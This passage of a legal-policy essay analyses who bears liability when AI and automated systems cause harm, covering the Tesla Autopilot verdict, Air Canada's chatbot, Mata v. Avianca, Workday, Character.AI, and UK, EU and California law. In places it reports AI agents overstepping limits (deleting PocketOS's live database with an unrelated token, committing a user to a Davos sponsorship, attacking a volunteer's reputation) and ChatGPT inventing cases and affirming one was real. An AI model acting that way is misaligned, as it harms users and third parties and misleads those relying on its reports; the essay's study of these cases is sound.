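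Tesla also says that the jury heard too much about other crashes, Elon Musk's predictions and the company's handling of data from the car. Its complaint about the data looks weaker than it did in August 2025, when Tesla could point out that Bloom had found no bad faith. In October she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. Without that data, which showed what the car had detected, the case might have gone differently.

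### How much of the punishment could survive

The punitive award may be easier to overturn than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, supports Tesla only on punitive damages. It cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected such damages in another Autopilot case. That court considered Autopilot state of the art and compliant with industry standards. Bloom let the jury award punitive damages despite that decision.

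Florida also limits most punitive awards to three times the compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, far more than the jury awarded. Tesla says the limit should be based on its own 33% share, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia agree. Tesla and the foundation argue that the US Constitution sets an even lower limit, equal to that share.

| If the appeal court | Compensatory ($ million) | Punitive ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
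|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Allows three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Allows no more than Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| Removes punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Finds Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The court could also order a new trial, and Tesla has asked for lower compensatory damages. If the limit on punitive damages does depend on Tesla's share, the driver's fault lowers both the compensatory damages Tesla owes and the maximum punitive damages.

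### A chatbot's promise to a passenger

The defence that a system acted on its own came up most directly in a dispute over Air Canada's bereavement fares. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

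Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada controlled the website and chose to put a chatbot there, while Moffatt could only ask questions and decide whether to believe the answers.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

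The airline also blamed Moffatt for missing the mistake, because the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

That decision is final, but it does not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal little evidence or explanation for its position, so a better-prepared argument from another company might lead a court to discuss the question more fully.

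### Lawyers who trusted invented cases

Users can also bear the whole responsibility. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, one of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research. A colleague then signed and filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

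In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. He based the penalty on lawyers' duty to check what they file, and wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers partly because they had stood by the cases after the court and the airline they were suing questioned whether the cases existed.

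This case fits the tool frame in its simplest form, because ChatGPT produced text and the lawyers decided what to do with it. They could have looked up every case in a legal database before filing, whereas McGee had seconds to react once his car reached the junction. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI shared the blame, because nobody had sued it and he was ruling on the lawyers' conduct.

### When the supplier makes part of the decision

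In *Mobley v. Workday*, control was shared between an employer and its software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems that Workday supplies to employers. Every employer rejected him, one of them in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions.

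In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of Mobley's case against Workday proceed. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She contrasted Workday with the supplier of a spreadsheet or email program, who takes no part in choosing candidates. She dismissed other claims, including the claim that Workday was an employment agency.

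"Agent" here means the company, not its software. Under the ruling, a supplier that takes over part of an employer's decision may therefore be directly liable for discrimination. The ruling doesn't make anyone vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated against anyone or how much of each hiring decision it made. Mobley would need evidence about both to win.

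### A chatbot app as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised a different question: whether product liability applies to a chatbot at all. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the company's app. He chose the characters and wrote to them, a model produced their replies, and the company decided how the app worked and who could use it. Garcia's claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

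In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. The company had argued that free speech protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to accept this at that early stage.

In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's decision to treat the app as a product. Other claimants can cite the judge's reasoning, but other courts don't have to follow it.

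### What happened to the two defences

The lawyers in *Mata* bore all the blame, McGee shared it with Tesla, and Air Canada could not shift any of it to Moffatt. The difference plausibly depends on what the user had a duty to check and whether the company gave them reason not to. The lawyers had a professional duty to check and plenty of time to do it. McGee had a duty to watch the road, but there was evidence that the car's design encouraged him to relax. Moffatt had no duty to check the airline's own statements.

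Who the victim is may also matter. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to use Autopilot and could not supervise it. A jury may be less willing to limit an injured bystander to a claim against a careless driver.

Companies have hardly tried the defence that an AI system was responsible for itself, and only Air Canada came close to it. Tesla and Workday instead argued that people remained in charge, which treats the system as a tool. Before McGee bought his car, however, a Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". When companies market a system as autonomous, a jury might be more willing to blame its designers than its users, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, which appeared before the verdict. If a company advertises a system as something like an agent and then defends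 it in court as a tool, the other side can cite the advertising. That argument was limited in Tesla's case because there was no evidence that McGee saw the commercial. Some legislatures have barred the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, without waiting for the courts.

The *Benavides* arguments could apply to a coding assistant whose logs show that a user approves every command within a second. If the assistant then deletes a customer's data, the customer's lawyer could argue that the developer knew approval had stopped working as a safeguard and did nothing. The developer would answer, like Tesla, that the user had final control. None of these five cases settles which argument would succeed, because none involved software that carried out a long series of actions by itself.

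These decisions are also a poor sample of disputes over harm from AI. A Canadian tribunal decided one under misrepresentation law, and American judges decided the others under rules on products, employment and lawyers' conduct. Most disputes end before a court rules on who is responsible. *Benavides* produced the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash partly because so many earlier claims against Tesla had been settled or dismissed. Settlements usually keep the evidence and the amount private, so nobody can tell whether the cases that reach a judge are typical.

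A court could not apply Tesla's 33% share of responsibility to the next crash as if it were a measurement. The claims against Tesla did not require proof of carelessness, so the jury had to weigh a driver's negligence against a product defect, and the two have no common unit. Another jury with the same evidence might have chosen 10% or 60%. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million, so Tesla's compensatory damages would have been $12.9 million or $77.4 million instead of $42.6 million.

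## Statutes and proposals for assigning liability and oversight

After harm has happened, a jury decides who was in control, and another jury may decide differently. Legislators can settle part of the question in advance. Britain has done this for self-driving cars, the European Union for software and certain uses of AI, and California for cases where a company tries to blame the AI itself. These laws differ in what they cover, and some potentially dangerous systems are not covered by any of them.

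### How a driver loses and regains responsibility

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has unusually detailed rules on passing control between a person and a machine. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road, so the car can't pass this test however well it steers, and the driver stays responsible.

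The government has to authorise each vehicle or type of vehicle. The authorisation specifies which features can drive the vehicle, where and in what conditions, and whether each needs a person ready to take over. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who sits ready to take control while a self-driving feature drives the car is the "user-in-charge". This person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The protection covers only the way the car drives, so a user who is drunk or has no licence can still be guilty of an offence. The protection can end after the car issues a "transition demand", a signal to take control within a set period.

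| When the car breaks a traffic law | Is the person guilty? |
|---|---|
| Before the transition demand | No |
| During the transition period, before the person takes over | No |
| After the period ends, if the person has not taken over | Possibly, but not if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the lack of response |
| After the person takes over, because of something the car did earlier | No, if they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to |

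The last row protects someone who takes the wheel a second before a collision that the car has already made unavoidable.

A defendant must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car failed to handle their lack of response safely, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This division is sensible because the company has the car's data, which the driver usually lacks.

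If the car commits a traffic offence, the government may change, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation under the Act, but the company is not convicted in the driver's place. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that applies lessons from both Acts to AI agents, explains that an insurer pays the victim promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever could best have prevented the harm.

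The weakest part of the scheme is the handover. The Act sets no minimum transition period and only directs the government to aim for one long enough for the user to prepare and then take control. Drivers take much longer to steer steadily again than to grab the wheel, so a period based on their first reaction would make them responsible too early. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes safety principles for the cars but leaves the handover to later rules.

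Most of this has yet to take effect. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Restrictions on the terms companies can use to market automated vehicles start earlier, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. These restrictions address the kind of overstated advertising that came up in *Benavides*.

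### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning that claimants don't have to prove carelessness. It defines software as a product, and the legal news service DataGuidance notes that its introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. English law probably does not impose strict liability for pure software.

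Several of its rules suit systems with shared control. A manufacturer usually isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale. But a software maker that can still send updates still controls the product, so it remains liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

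A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service becomes a manufacturer too. An employer that only switches a coding assistant to a more permissive mode probably wouldn't become one, because the developer supplied that mode and should have considered its risks.

The most important rule for intermediate systems is that a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Under this rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position in *Benavides* could owe the victims all $129 million of their losses, rather than its 33% share, and would have to try to recover the driver's $86.43 million share from him. A developer therefore can't reduce a victim's compensation because a programmer approved a command, but it can if the victim was also at fault.

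The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut these presumptions, and can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might still defeat the family's claim in the Law Commission's household robot example.

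However, the directive allows only people, not companies, to claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. It would not cover most of the harm that AI agents did in the incidents of early 2026.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defective assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes | Private data |
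| An agent deletes PocketOS's live database | No | Business data, and the victim is a company |
| An agent commits its user to a sponsorship at Davos | No | An unwanted bill is not injury or damage to property or data |
| An agent attacks a volunteer's reputation | Only if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Damage to reputation alone is not on the list |

In the last case, the victim might have no claim under the directive even with such an injury, because the agent ran on free software and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims in all these cases can still sue under national contract law or for negligence, but they would usually have to show that someone broke a promise or was careless.

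### The duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

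The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this duty, which was due to start in August 2026. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the delayed duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* advises companies not to slow their preparations.

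One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for turning the duties into engineering requirements were unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the others. Developers therefore have no official standard for effective oversight, and Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors. An interface could offer every control Article 14 lists and people could still approve nearly everything.

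The AI Act also draws a line similar to the one between tools and agents. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. This exemption is reasonable for software that sorts job applications by date, but less so for software that drafts a recommendation, because reviewers may come to accept its drafts without checking them.

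Whether the oversight duty applies to an agent depends on what people use it for. Ordinary programming is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to supervise the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Recruitment is on the list, so the duty would normally cover software like Workday's.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) move AI in machinery from the Act's full high-risk regime to the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, so the change affects who enforces the rules more than what they require.

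Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 that focuses more on what an agent can do. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance, and to decide when a person must approve an action, such as when it is irreversible. This approach would suit the incidents of 2026 much better than a list of sectors does. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, and those that give a test agent access to live data probably don't read such guidance.

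### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California law AB 316 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Yao notes that it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

AB 316 would stop companies from arguing, as Air Canada came close to doing, that the AI itself is to blame, but they could still say, as Tesla and Workday did, that a person remained in control. Defendants can also still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and blame each other. The law doesn't help the court divide the blame among the people and companies involved.

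### What rules based on generality miss

The EU and California also regulate AI models themselves, whatever people use them for. Both sets of rules depend on how general a model is, so a dangerous specialised model could fall outside both.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines ask whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 calculations and can generate language, or images or video from text. California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier" models to report critical safety incidents, and requires the largest of these developers to publish safety frameworks. A frontier model must be "designed for generality of output", adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

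Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants, is a useful test case. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train such a model is

6 × number of parameters × amount of training data

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 calculations.

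| Rule | Threshold | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | Over 10^23, and generates language, images or video | 22 times over the first part, but generates DNA |
| California frontier model | Over 10^26, and designed for general output | About 45 times too small, and specialised |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Over 10^23, if trained mainly on biological sequences | 22 times over |

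Evo 2 therefore probably falls outside both current laws. Under the Commission's test, the AI Act would probably not cover it, though its supporters could argue that it performs many distinct tasks within biology. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Evo 2's exclusion doesn't mean it is dangerous, since its developers took a precaution and found that it worked. But the same definitions would exclude a similar model whose developers had taken no precautions.

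A specialised hacking model is harder to classify. California counts the calculations used to train the original model along with those used in any later training, so a hacking model built from a frontier model could exceed the state's computing threshold. Its developer could still argue that the specialised model was no longer designed for general output.

There is a case for relying on generality, because a general model can contribute to many kinds of harm, including some that its developer never considered, and only a few rich companies can train the largest ones. A much lower threshold for every model would burden university laboratories that pose little risk. The revoked American order avoided this by lowering the threshold only for models trained mainly on biological data, and by requiring their developers to report to the government rather than meet a full set of safety duties. That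 is a better design than a single threshold. Models that exceeded the lower threshold could get the kind of expert assessment that researchers have already applied to biological tools.

### Five levels for dividing liability

In their Interface brief, Soder, Smakman and colleagues propose that liability for AI agents should follow control, as they think it does in British law on cars. They sort agents into five levels based on how broad an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to the outside world. A Level 1 agent does a narrow task under close supervision, while a Level 5 agent chooses and carries out its own actions with very little human involvement.

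Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers more of it at the higher ones. Interface is inconsistent about where the change begins. In the summary, responsibility starts to shift at Levels 3 and 4, but the main text treats the user as "in charge" up to Level 3, where many intermediate systems would fall. Interface also suggests that strict liability might suit Level 5, and Level 4 if the agent's built-in checks don't reduce the risk enough.

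Soder and colleagues expect this to encourage better controls, because a developer could reduce its liability by building a Level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before spending money. But a developer could also reduce its liability by adding approval requests that hardly anyone reads. Suppose a Level 5 agent causes $1,000 of expected losses a month, and its developer bears 80% of them. Adding approval requests lowers the agent to Level 3 and the developer's share to 20%. If users stop 13.6% of the harm, the proportion of dangerous commands that human testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment, the losses fall to $864. The developer's bill falls from $800 to about $173, although the agent is only slightly safer.

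The brief partly anticipates this by recommending that developers include safeguards for when human oversight fails, based on research into how people use computers. That would work if courts considered what users could realistically catch instead of assigning liability based on the level alone.

Soder and colleagues focus more on the opposite danger, that if less control always meant less liability, people might release a highly autonomous agent carelessly because they expected the developer to pay. They argue that neither users nor developers should escape liability entirely, so a user would still have to take care in choosing and deploying an agent. They acknowledge that no authority approves AI agents before use, as the government will for cars, and that nobody has a reliable way to measure the levels.

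The comparison with cars supports the general principle better than the scale. The Automated Vehicles Act sets a threshold based on whether anyone needs to monitor the vehicle, and a precise rule for the moment of handover, but it has no numbered levels. A coding assistant can change modes within a minute, so a rule about who was in control at each moment would probably be more useful than a label for the whole product.

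### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao proposes classifying the step that caused the harm. In *pure tool use*, a person directs each step, and ordinary product liability applies if the tool is faulty. In *joint planning*, a person and an AI each contribute part of a plan. Either the person sets the goal and the AI works out how to reach it, or the AI makes a recommendation and the person carries it out. In *autonomous drift*, the AI replaces the person's goal with one of its own.

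A court would use the agent's log to answer four questions that distinguish joint planning from drift. Yao applies these questions to the Davos sponsorship, and they lead to a similar answer for PocketOS.

| Question | Davos | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to get a talk or meetings | Yes, to do work on a test system |
| Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harmful act? | Yes, it negotiated a way in | Probably, it was trying to fix a login problem |
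| Was the act within the agent's scope and permissions? | Depends on what the user had authorised | Doubtful, since it used a token from an unrelated file |
| Did it do something high-risk without confirmation? | Yes, it made a large financial commitment | Yes, it deleted data |

Both are joint planning, because the agent chose a bad way to pursue the user's real goal. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Heyneman asked for access to Davos but did not choose the sponsorship, so liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer if the agent could make such promises without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

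A client can often avoid liability for a contractor's actions because the victim can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao would hold the developer liable instead, as the party that gave the agent dangerous tools and set no limits. That may be fair, but the claimant would have to show that the developer designed the product badly, and could argue this without comparing the agent to a contractor.

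Yao's account of drift has the same problem. It relies on the rule that an employer is not liable for a worker who abandons the job for a private purpose, which courts call a frolic. This rule explains why the user should not be liable but not why the developer should be strictly liable, so Yao again turns to product liability to justify that.

Developers also control most of the logs, so the party most likely to be sued would hold the main evidence. Yao proposes that courts treat missing or selective records as a sign of defective design and make the developer disprove the claim. The EU directive already has a similar rule for companies that refuse to disclose evidence.

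The proposal's most practical part is a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would need confirmation before any act that is irreversible, financially significant, legally important or likely to affect other people. It would also have to show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A user could relax these controls, but only knowingly and for specific actions. For example, permission to "send replies autonomously" would not allow the agent to invent damaging claims about a stranger.

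Yao concedes that people may get used to the confirmation requests and stop reading them, and that nobody has tested the standard on court decisions or users. The standard would still improve on current practice, because coding assistants mostly restrict technically risky actions, such as running commands, not legally or financially risky ones.

### Treating the system's behaviour as evidence

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that the law of negligence and other civil wrongs is designed for either a tool under a person's control or a person who can answer for their own acts, and that "Modern AI is neither". They imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say that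 its product has many legitimate uses.

One proposal is to examine an AI system's behaviour for signs of what people intended, could foresee and took care to prevent. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems involved each contributed to the harm, and use it to divide responsibility among the people and companies.

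The first of these substitutes is the weakest. Measurements of goal-seeking have depended on which outcomes the researchers chose to examine, so two expert witnesses could choose different outcomes and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. Even a reliable measurement would not show that the developer intended or foresaw what the system pursued.

Mukherjee and Chang can answer that they don't attribute a mind to the AI. They call their idea a legal fiction, like treating a company as a person, and use it to "see through" the system to the human choices behind it. This answer works well for safety features, which people design and a court can inspect. In the market report example, learning that the developer let the AI create agents without limiting what they copied would be more useful than deciding whether the AI had something like an intention to copy. The graph could also help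 when a model, a scaffold and a cloud service come from different companies, as they did at PocketOS.

### Always a human, or sometimes the AI

AB 316 and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on English law both assume that a person or company must ultimately be responsible. Brensing (2026) objects in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that this works only while humans have real control. Once a system chooses its own goals and strategies, the person held legally responsible may have had no real say in what it did. Other writers have described an "orphan" AI, whose owner has disappeared, leaving nobody to sue.

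Brensing proposes giving advanced AI systems a limited legal personality, without assuming that they are conscious. An AI would operate through a company with a fixed purpose, owned by a second company under human control. The operating company could own assets, sign contracts and pay damages. People could reverse the arrangement if it went badly.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki had already warned that companies run by algorithms could help people evade responsibility. An owner could put a risky agent in a company that held only €50,000, then abandon the company when the agent caused €1 million of damage. Brensing replies that the human-controlled company would remain ultimately liable. But if that company pays the €1 million, the victim gains little from being able to sue the AI's company as well.

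The case for giving intermediate systems legal personality is weak because humans still control them. Somebody chose the permission mode, supplied the token or left out the spending limit. An agent that keeps running after its owner disappears would be a better reason for new law, but a duty to register a responsible owner and include an off-switch might solve most of that problem.

### Whether existing law is enough

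Yao thinks the common law already has the necessary doctrines and lacks only a method for applying them to a log. The UK taskforce and the Lawfare essay reach similar conclusions.

Some older laws can apply to AI agents. Most American states, including California, have a statute on electronic transactions from around 1999, under which software can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed its actions. Legislators wrote it with simple ordering systems in mind, but its wording also fits an agent that negotiates overnight. If such a statute applied to the Davos sponsorship, the main dispute would be whether the agent had authority to agree to it, and courts have long experience with questions about authority.

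Mukherjee and Chang would reply that old doctrines depend on intention, knowledge and the ability to supervise, which all become harder to show when an agent plans its own steps. This argument is stronger as a point about proof than as an objection to the doctrines themselves. A court can already find that a developer should have required confirmation before a deletion. But the victim will have difficulty obtaining the logs, paying an expert to interpret them and working out which of several companies to sue. For a loss of a few thousand dollars, this could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

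New legislation is therefore most useful where it changes who has to prove what and who pays first. The EU directive does this through its presumptions and its rule against reducing compensation because of a third party's mistake, and Britain does it through its insurance scheme for cars. Neither depends on whether the system was a tool or an agent. Soder and colleagues suggest similar insurance for AI agents, and Yao proposes lower premiums for systems that request confirmation and keep reliable logs.

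Insurers have begun to sell such policies. Yao cites one that the American insurer HSB launched for small businesses in March 2026. But to set a fair price, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause harm and how much that harm costs. A law requiring deployers to report serious losses and the number of tasks their agents attempted would help supply those figures.
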